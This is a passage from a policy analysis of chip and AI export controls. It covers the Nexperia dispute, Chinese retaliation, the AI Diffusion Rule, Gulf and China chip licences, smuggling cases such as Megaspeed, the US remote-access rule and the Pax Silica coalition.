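At almost the same time, the Dutch government used a Cold War emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia. In early October, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and an independent administrator took over Wingtech's voting rights. The Dutch government denied responding to American pressure, but according to court documents that Tan cites, Dutch officials had told Nexperia that it might win an exemption from the Entity List if it removed Zhang.

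China then stopped Nexperia and its subcontractors from exporting components from China. By late October Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that they might have to close factories. Carmakers would have paid many times the usual price for these cheap parts, but they could not find enough certified chips.

Trump and Xi settled the most urgent part of the dispute without the Dutch. Under their truce, the United States suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a year, and on 1 November China announced that it would ease the export stop. But European carmakers did not find a workaround for the shortage until January 2026. By then the Dutch government had reversed its order as a gesture of goodwill.

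#### Two sets of courts

After the Dutch government backed down, court-appointed managers still ran Nexperia, so Wingtech did not regain control of its company. Wingtech sued in China for 8 billion yuan ($1.12 billion), accusing Nexperia and others of helping to enforce "discriminatory restrictive measures" (China Daily, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). Chinese anti-sanctions law uses the same phrase. By early September 2026, a court in Dongguan had frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in several Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, 2026). Nexperia said its daily operations would not suffer (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*).

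In early November Nexperia sued Wingtech and other defendants in Amsterdam for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a separate supply chain in China that competes with its own. Wingtech denies this (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026)). A week later the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the order had no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). The governments' truce restored some shipments within weeks, but a year later the company was still split between the Dutch and Chinese legal systems, and neither accepted the other's orders.

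The Netherlands suffered this retaliation although it had not joined a new export control. Tan considers the Chinese export stop a likely response to the American rule on subsidiaries, which the United States had adopted alone. The Dutch government knew the rule was coming, but the two governments had no joint plan for a Chinese response. The Dutch order probably provoked China as well, because the Dutch government used it to take control of a Chinese owner's property only days before the stop.

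### Pressure on Japan

Japan faced similar pressure in 2026 after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke about a possible Japanese intervention in a conflict over Taiwan. China accused Japan of remilitarising, and Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment were not the cause. In February China put some Japanese entities on its export control list and 20 others, including Subaru and Mitsubishi Materials, on a watch list, saying it could not verify how those 20 used Chinese dual-use goods.

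In June China's Commerce Ministry urged Japanese businesses to press their government to correct its "mistakes", according to a headline beside Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). Beijing was using the companies' losses to put pressure on Tokyo, much as Washington threatens foreign firms to win over their governments. The appeal suggests that four months of restrictions had not changed Takaichi's position. The episode shows that China can punish a member of the chip coalition over an unrelated quarrel, so a government cannot protect its companies just by keeping its export controls modest.

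### Beijing's case

China says it is responding to discrimination. In November 2026, after the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies over their dealings with Cuba, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "rapidly rolling out a series of discriminatory and restrictive measures" and reserved the right to respond (Global Times' *China urges US to correct wrongful practices over sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026)). The ministry says the 2026 decrees protect China's sovereignty, security and development and are not aimed at any particular country.

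The order of events supports much of this account. China's metal controls followed Dutch and American restrictions within days, and the United States claimed authority over foreign-made chips five years before China claimed it over foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths. Beijing's argument is weaker in the case of Japan, because China objected mainly to a prime minister's remarks. SIPRI says that China's controls go far beyond the lists agreed in forums such as Wassenaar, and that other governments do not think China has explained why its security requires them. Many American chip controls also go beyond those lists.

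### How the coalitions responded

Some governments withdrew or weakened their measures. The Dutch gave up their order on Nexperia, and EU governments removed the power to designate risky countries from the draft cybersecurity law, reportedly because they feared Chinese retaliation. CTILS also cites China's sanctions on two Lithuanian banks in August 2025, which followed EU sanctions on two Chinese financial institutions. The EU lifted its sanctions on 23 April 2026, and China lifted its own the next day. The commentary concludes that countermeasures can make a sanctioning government reconsider, but the dates alone do not show why the EU lifted its sanctions.

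On the same day in April, the EU also sanctioned several other Chinese companies for supplying Russia's arms industry. China responded within a day by banning dual-use exports to seven European entities, officially because of their links to arms sales to Taiwan. The EU still adopted another package of Russia sanctions in July, so retaliation did not break the coalition against Russia, which European governments consider vital to their own security. Japan and the Netherlands have also kept their controls on chipmaking equipment. Retaliation seems to discourage new commitments more than it reverses old ones, and it gives the Dutch one more reason to oppose the MATCH Act.

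The United States and the EU signed a memorandum in April 2026 to cooperate on critical minerals, from exploration to recycling, and the American-led Pax Silica partnership has similar aims. New mines and refineries take years, so these agreements offer little protection against a halt in Chinese exports in the near term. Tan therefore proposes that coalition members jointly restrict exports of machine tools or aircraft parts to China if it cuts off any one of them. The United States and the EU together buy more than 30 per cent of China's exports, which would give such a threat some weight. But members that China had not targeted would have to accept losses to support the one it had, and China could test their commitment by targeting a small member.

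The United States negotiated for itself, trading a pause in its rule on subsidiaries for a pause in China's October rare earth controls. Both pauses now expire on 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). No ally had adopted the rule on subsidiaries, so the exchange did not directly undo anything the allies had agreed to, but it showed them that Washington would bargain with Beijing over controls it had justified on security grounds. Tan argues that Washington further damaged allied cooperation by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China, because those chips are made with the EUV machines that the Netherlands had given up selling there.

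Washington has not offered to trade away all of its controls. On 15 November 2026, less than a week after both sides extended the truce, it issued a new rule on remote access to advanced AI chips in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). Allies deciding whether to match an American control have to guess whether Washington will keep it or offer to drop it at the next summit with Beijing.

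## AI chips: country tiers, bilateral deals and new licence rules

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and Nvidia sells far more of them than any competitor. But TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones in Taiwan, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Manufacturers such as Super Micro build the chips into servers and sell them, often through intermediaries, to data centres around the world. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States claim jurisdiction over the chips at every step, but US officials need the local government's help to search a warehouse in Malaysia or arrest a broker in Singapore.

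### What makes a chip need a licence

Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its performance, its destination and where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. BIS measures total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100, long the standard chip for training large AI models, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023 BIS has controlled chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker chips with high performance for their area.

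Nvidia has twice designed chips to stay under the export limits. The first rule, in October 2022, covered only powerful chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut that rate to 400 and kept selling otherwise similar chips to China. After BIS dropped the data-rate condition a year later, Nvidia introduced the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370, just below the limit of 2,400 for chips with lower performance density.

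The 2023 rule also covered companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever they operated. A Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba therefore needed a licence to buy an H100 chip. Until November 2026, it could usually rent one in a Malaysian data centre without a licence.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three groups. Most of the rule was due to take effect on 15 May.

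| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and Germany | Almost no restrictions |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states | About 50,000 H100s or their equivalent per country from 2025 to 2027, or twice that with a government agreement |
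| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia and others | None |

A company in the middle group could also buy about 1,700 H100 equivalents a year without a licence. This exception was meant for research and small businesses, but the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) points out that a buyer could set up shell companies. Thirty of them could have bought 51,000 H100 equivalents in a year, more than the ordinary limit for a country over three years.

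Large cloud companies could exceed the national limits if they met strict security and reporting standards and became trusted operators. An American company with that status had to keep most of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put up to 25 per cent in middle-group countries, with no more than 7 per cent in any one of them. A company with a million chips, for example, could have placed up to 70,000 in India.

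The rule gave governments a reason to align with Washington. A middle-group country could double its limit by adopting American security standards. The top group already included the states whose factories and machines the chip supply depended on. But the rule did not describe any way for a country to move up a group, which Carnegie considers a mistake. India and Israel complained about their placement. The rule put ten EU members in the top group and 17 in the middle one, and the European Commission objected publicly. Nvidia and the software company Oracle argued that the limits would push customers towards Chinese suppliers.

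On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Because the rule never took effect, there is no evidence on whether its limits would have reduced smuggling. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026. For the 18 months before that, companies were unsure which parts still mattered.

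### Chips for the Gulf states

President Trump announced large chip deals while visiting the Gulf the week his administration dropped the rule. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia still needed American licences under the 2023 controls, so he could offer them licences.

| Country | Announced or reported in May 2025 | Licences approved by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies' data centres | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips or their equivalent for G42, and a separate allowance for Microsoft |
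| Saudi Arabia | 18,000 GB300 chips for the state-backed company Humain, and several hundred thousand over five years | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips or their equivalent for Humain |

The GB300 belongs to Blackwell, the chip generation after the H100's, and has at least twice the H100's computing power. G42's first allowance alone therefore exceeded the ordinary limit that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for the whole of the Emirates, but it was a small part of the half million chips a year reported in May. The Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those they built at home, and the licences came with security and reporting conditions.

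In these deals, the United States used chips as a side payment. G42 had agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, so access to American technology also helped to enforce a vendor exclusion. A bilateral deal can include terms that would not fit in a general rule, but Carnegie warned that negotiating dozens of them would overwhelm American officials, who had needed months to help arrange Microsoft's deal with G42. It also warned that generous terms would move a strategic industry to states that do not share American interests. Supporters replied that the Gulf states would otherwise buy from Huawei, but Huawei was making too few AI chips in 2025 for that to be an immediate danger.

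### Licences for sales to China

The administration also reversed its policy on chip exports to China. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip there, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

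In December 2025 Trump offered China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, in return for a 25 per cent share. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. In January 2026 BIS replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States and could ship China at most half as many as they sold to American customers. Reuters reported that Beijing first told its customs officers to keep the H200 out, then let several large companies order more than 400,000. According to Faisal, Washington was still allowing H200 sales case by case in early December 2026.

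The reversals made it harder for partner governments to justify strict enforcement. A Malaysian official who stopped a shipment of H200s in 2025 would have been enforcing a restriction that Washington was about to relax.

### Resale and rented chips

Chinese companies obtained restricted chips by smuggling and by renting. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody reports smuggled goods, and a buyer can pass servers through several companies before they become untraceable.

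Renting chips abroad leaves more records. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and used rented Nvidia servers there to train AI models. The chips never entered China, so the controls on shipments did not apply.

#### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, may have been involved in both practices. It was formerly part of a Chinese gaming company and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that it had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in Thairath Online. More than half were Blackwell chips.

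AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's internal records list $13.3 billion of contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025. One entry is a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems linked to Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The order was part of an agreement to supply computing power from data centres abroad. Each system was priced at about $3.5 million, roughly the price of a 72-chip rack, so the order may have covered more than 30,000 chips. The records do not identify the final users or show any hardware reaching China.

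American prosecutors allege that hardware reached China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges on 8 December against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, and two men formerly associated with Super Micro. According to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), prosecutors accuse them in the indictment of diverting more than $2.5 billion worth of servers to China for Megaspeed and others. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, that would be about 70,000 chips, half the central estimate for all smuggling in 2024. One of the three has pleaded not guilty, and the other two are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

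The case also shows how slowly the US government can add companies to the Entity List. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put the company on its own no-sell list the next month, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The government took another 17 months to add Megaspeed, several affiliates and Apex to the Entity List. Liang (2026) reports in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* that Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denies diverting chips.

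### What Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan enforce

Singapore says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute fraud. In early 2025 its prosecutors charged three men over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. The alleged offences involved more than $390 million, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. Home affairs minister K. Shanmugam said Singapore had acted on an anonymous tip and not at another state's request, Fortune (2025) reported. Singaporean and American officials also jointly inspected Megaspeed.

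Singapore can use fraud law to punish a middleman who lies to a supplier, without enforcing American policy. But fraud law does not cover a sale in which the supplier knows where the servers are going.

In July 2025, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting or transferring Nvidia chips, according to CryptoRank. The permits can stop chips from leaving Malaysia, but they do not prevent Chinese customers from renting them there. Beijing had already objected to "coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China" when Malaysia was looking into such rentals, Fortune (2025) reported.

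Taiwan has the strongest position because TSMC makes the chips. Taiwan added Huawei to its own list of restricted companies in June 2025. CSIS estimates that more than two million AI processor dies made by TSMC ended up with Huawei before TSMC discovered the problem in 2024. That was enough for up to a million of Huawei's 910C chips, which use two dies each. TSMC's failure to identify one customer may therefore have given China more chips than years of smuggling, although each was less powerful than an H100.

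### The rule on remote access

The American rule in force since 19 November 2026 applies to rented computing power. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s or about 300 Blackwell chips, which fit into four or five racks. BIS counts linked sites together, so a data centre cannot avoid the threshold by dividing work among them.

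BIS controls the sale and transfer of chips rather than directly prohibiting their rental, but it treats a later change in a chip's use as a new transfer. The hardest cases are therefore data centres that already own their chips. Those that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable, but an operator that needs new Nvidia chips every year still has a strong reason to comply.

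The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company. In 2025 Carnegie predicted that new controls on Southeast Asia would move smuggling to other parts of Asia or to Latin America and lead to further rounds of controls. BIS has included Brazil in the same round as the Southeast Asian countries.

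Malaysia and Singapore received no exemption in return for their own enforcement, unlike South Korea under the 2022 Russia controls. The exemption for American-owned data centres favours American cloud companies over local ones, which may make it harder for these governments to argue that cooperation serves their own interests.

### Two chip bills in Congress

Congress is trying to limit the president's freedom to relax the controls. The defense bill released on 8 December 2026 includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld report that it would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports and direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access.

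The version introduced in the House copied the procedure for arms sales, in which Congress receives notice of a sale and can pass a resolution to block it. The president can veto such a resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The ban on Blackwell chips would be a firmer constraint because it would not require a new vote for each sale. It would also assure partner governments that, at least for 18 months, the president could not trade it away at a summit with China.

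The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips. They could do this by measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is within a certain distance. If a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre responded too slowly to a server in Malaysia, it would deserve an inspection. The method could expose smuggling, but it would not show who was renting a chip that had not been moved. Tracking could also give Beijing an argument against American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a back door, citing proposals in Congress to track chips.

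In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defense bill. Nvidia's influence fell after lawmakers learned of a personal relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former head of Megaspeed. In early December they questioned him about whether he had knowingly helped to divert chips. Huang had told Congress that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. According to The Business Times, the renewed criticism of Nvidia persuaded lawmakers to back the bills.

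### Does denial slow China or help its chip industry?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the controls have failed. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. Chinese developers who cannot rely on Nvidia have to adapt their software to domestic chips, and their orders pay for the next generation of those chips. Revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, rose from about 65 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. The controls also reduce Nvidia's sales in China, which brought in about $17 billion, or 13 per cent of its revenue, in its 2025 financial year.

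Huawei's plans also support the argument. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. On this view, the United States is giving up China's dependence on American chips, which it could have used for years, in exchange for a delay that Chinese engineers are already shortening.

Supporters of denying chips to China compare total computing power instead of the number of chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations in late 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output could double and still fall further behind because Nvidia's is growing faster. The supply of memory also limits Huawei's production. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected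 the Chinese manufacturer CXMT to make about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. Each of Huawei's 910C chips needs eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 250,000 chips, less than half the number Huawei planned to make.

Evidence from Chinese companies also supports this side. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance for computing power in Southeast Asia, according to AsiaOne. It would probably not have done so if equally good domestic chips had been available. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money.

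The two sides differ mainly over what limits Chinese production. If Huawei lacks customers, American sales take business from it and slow its progress. But if it is short of machines and memory, it can sell every chip it makes, and imported H200s add to China's total. The 2025 figures fit the second case better. Beijing's order that state-funded data centres use domestic chips also guarantees Huawei some customers, whatever Washington allows American companies to sell. Huang's argument will be stronger if Chinese factories overcome their shortages, because Chinese chipmakers would then have to compete for buyers. How soon that happens depends largely on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies make the machines and advanced memory that China lacks.

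## Pax Silica, the declaration on AI supply chains

On 12 December 2025 the United States and six partners signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington. The name joins the Latin word for peace to silica, the compound that manufacturers refine into silicon for chips. The partners want to cooperate across the whole AI supply chain, from mines and power plants to chips and AI models, and to reduce "excessive dependencies". They did not name China, although it is the obvious source of most of those dependencies. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads the initiative. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, none of which had to change a law or refuse a sale to join.

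### What signatories agree to

The *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes the full declaration. The governments state what they affirm, recognise, encourage, seek and intend, but they do not promise any particular action.

| Subject | What the governments say they will do |
|---|---|
| Trusted suppliers | "support the promotion" of a trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors |
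| Minerals | "encourage efforts to partner" on refining and processing |
| Computing and AI models | "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" |
| Sensitive technology | "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their respective policies |
| Dumping and other non-market practices | take "complementary actions as appropriate" |

The word "respective" in the declaration leaves each government in charge of its own export controls. Unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, Pax Silica has no common control list, so an exporter cannot use it to find out whether a product needs a licence. The declaration also has no deadlines, voting rules or penalties. Ng (2025), in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, described it as non-binding. The European Commission later confirmed that it has no legal force, according to Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax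 Silica comes at cost of AI independence*.

The governments also did not define a trusted vendor. Germany and Greece signed the declaration in 2026, when high-risk suppliers still provided about half or more of their mobile radio equipment. A government can therefore endorse "trusted information networks" while keeping Huawei equipment in its own networks, as several did under the Clean Network.

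### How the membership grew

The first seven signatories were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined in January 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), and India followed in February. Finland, Norway, the Philippines and Sweden had joined by the second summit in June. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama joined that week, bringing the total to 24, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.

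ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* counts 25 signatories by August. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, or 25 without Taiwan. The number may have risen since. The copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* that Lithuania's government published in September has no signatures.

The 35 countries often mentioned in news reports signed a separate document, the AI Opportunity Statement of 25 June 2026. Its signatories favour regulation that encourages innovation. They also agreed to explore joint exports of AI technology and to make it easier for venture capital to cross borders, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Bahrain signed this statement without joining Pax Silica. Helberg presented the statement as a choice of opportunity over restriction, according to The National's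 *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Signing it is therefore even weaker evidence than joining Pax Silica that a country would join an export control.

### What members bring

The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) finds that Washington chose members mainly for what they could contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, Britain and Israel are strong in parts of chip design, and Sweden makes 5G equipment. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar offer energy and state investment funds.

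India's admission shows how flexible this standard was. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* attributed India's absence in December 2025 to an industry that had not reached the technological frontier at any critical stage. Two months later India signed on the last day of its own AI summit, sooner than Bhandari (2026) had thought likely in a Carnegie Endowment piece. Indian industry cannot have changed much in that time. Washington evidently came to value India's engineers and mineral processing, or wanted a large democracy in the group. The June entrants broadened the membership further to include Panama, which has a canal, and Chile, which has lithium, although neither country makes advanced chips.

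Bean reports complaints that the membership is inconsistent because Canada and Mexico are missing. Canada mines critical minerals and Mexico packages and tests chips, so both would have ranked above some members on a strict test of capability.

Taiwan is central to chip production but has not signed the declaration. It takes part through a separate statement, presumably because many members do not recognise it as a state and would not want to sign beside it.

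The EU attended the first summit only as a guest. When it joined, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented cooperation with partners as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. France saw the initiative as a threat to that sovereignty and called it an attempt to "colonize Europe", a phrase that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted from Euronews. Ding Chun, a specialist on Europe at Fudan University, told Global Times that Europe could face American extraterritorial rules and pressure to buy American technology. The declaration gives Washington no such powers, but American law already does, as ASML found in 2023.

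### The Dutch signature

The Netherlands attended the first summit but did not sign, despite repeated American requests. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in June 2026, shortly before the Commission did. The Government of the Netherlands (2026) said it hoped for more AI financing, more high-tech jobs and a stronger trading position, and did not mention export controls. In November the same government rejected the MATCH Act.

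These positions are compatible because a signatory supports only the enforcement of each country's own policies. The Dutch could join without giving up their authority over ASML's licences. But they gained no protection from American law, since the declaration does not oblige the United States to consult a partner before regulating that partner's companies. The State Department runs Pax Silica, while Congress wrote the MATCH Act and kept working on it after the Dutch signed. The United States gained Dutch support for the coalition but not the tighter controls that many in Congress consider the most valuable thing the Netherlands could offer.

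### Money, cargo and minerals

The initiative has announced several projects, but there is little evidence yet of money spent on them. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) examined the American funding records up to mid-November.

| Project | Planned American money | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund, for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains | $250 million in foreign assistance, announced in March 2026 | No documented spending |
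| Silicon Highway, for checking cargo, starting in Panama | Up to $50 million, announced in August 2026 | Applications closed on 20 August; no confirmed award |
| Industrial hub in the Philippines | No confirmed sum | Planned; large protests |

The State Department said it would work with Congress to provide the $250 million. It also hopes to attract private investors and state funds, and in March it announced an investor consortium. According to the Atlantic Council, at least three members have promised money through their sovereign wealth funds. The American contribution would be small for this industry even if Congress provided all of it. Elcano notes that the European Chips Act mobilised more than €43 billion and still had limited success.

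Silicon Highway appears to be the funded version of Pax Pass, a project that Helberg introduced in June. Software would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and use AI to estimate each shipment's risk. Approved shippers would clear customs faster, but customs officers would still make the decisions under national law. Applicants had only eight days to bid. The public listing showed total funding of zero, a discrepancy that Bureaucracy Times could not explain. The $50 million would also have to pay for any expansion beyond Panama.

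The partners plan a hub in the Philippines about the size of 3,000 football fields, or roughly 16 square kilometres if these are American football fields. Tens of thousands of people protested against it, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* argues that the initiative could also change the region's security arrangements. A government that joined for the investment may therefore have to defend a wider alignment with Washington to its own public.

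Minerals are the group's hardest problem. Elcano expects some dependence on Chinese refining to last at least a decade, even if other countries build refineries. The Atlantic Council, writing before the June summit, argued that Australia and India could not supply enough minerals for the group. It criticised Washington for planning a separate trade bloc for minerals and proposed that Pax Silica finance refineries in the countries that mine them. The accession of Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan improves the group's access to ore, but it would still need new refineries.

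### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten of the members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the original seven plus India, Qatar and the Emirates. Open Magazine reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were likely to sign the following week. Ten days after the signing, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still referred to the United States and nine partners.

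The new text is more specific about what needs protection. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes two categories, sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies are those whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. They include materials, knowledge and manufacturing capacity as well as finished products. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate shipments.

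The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of national protections and proposed five working groups, on security and resilience, innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chain cooperation, and secure industrial hubs. The definitions describe possible harms but set no technical thresholds, so two governments could accept them and still disagree about whether a particular etching machine is sensitive. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

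### A signal, a supply club or groundwork for restrictions

Elcano reads the original declaration as a political message that introduced no new chip policy. In its view, Washington was telling other governments that they would have to choose a side if they wanted to share in the most advanced technology. Elcano predicted that countries would split into allies, who would get priority in a crisis, and clients, who could buy chips and AI services on American terms.

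The lack of binding duties and documented spending supports the view that Pax Silica is mostly a signal. There is less evidence of the predicted division. In November 2025, before the initiative existed, the United States approved equal numbers of advanced Nvidia chips for companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Emirates later joined Pax Silica, while Saudi Arabia had not signed by June 2026. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the day the United States issued a rule requiring licences for many advanced chips sent to the country.

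The promise of access to AI models was not kept either. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the American company Anthropic to disable its latest models for all foreign nationals, The National reported. The order made no exception for Pax Silica partners, although they had listed frontier models among the technologies they would cooperate on. A State Department representative said the coalition was built on the understanding that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible.

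These cases also count against the idea of a supply club, in which governments cooperate because membership brings benefits that outsiders cannot get. The Atlantic Council sees more potential in Pax Silica because it covers energy, minerals, chips and networks together and offers members a "concierge" service for buying American AI products. But foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the main American AI export programme, which makes the offer less attractive to countries with their own AI industries. Eighteen governments and institutions joined within eight months, presumably because they expected some benefit, but joining required so little of them that a small benefit could have been enough.

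Science and Technology Daily takes the harshest view, accusing the members of "blockading the AI supply chain" in the name of security and predicting that they will raise their own costs and lose markets. Nothing the members have adopted so far blocks a sale to China. The accusation is more plausible as a prediction, because a working group could draft technical definitions that each government then adopts under its own law, much as several governments did with quantum computers after Russia obstructed Wassenaar. The cargo system in Panama could help detect diversion as well as speed up trade. Some companies are already preparing for stricter requirements. In February 2026 the Emirati company G42 announced a framework for showing that it meets Pax Silica's security demands, according to Middle East AI News.

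Any joint restriction would still need the cooperation of the governments that control the chokepoints. The ten San Francisco signatories include the United States, Japan and South Korea, which gives them considerable power over the supply of chipmaking equipment and advanced memory. But the Netherlands and Taiwan were not among them on 15 November, and without the Dutch the signatories could not close the gaps in restrictions on lithography equipment.

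## AI models: restrictions on Chinese developers and on model weights

Many governments keep Chinese AI models off official computers, much as some keep Huawei out of mobile networks. The United States has also tried to keep the most capable American models from China. Both are harder than restricting equipment, because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set in training, can copy them to another server. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access online. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three leading Chinese developers, publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models.

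### The measures against DeepSeek

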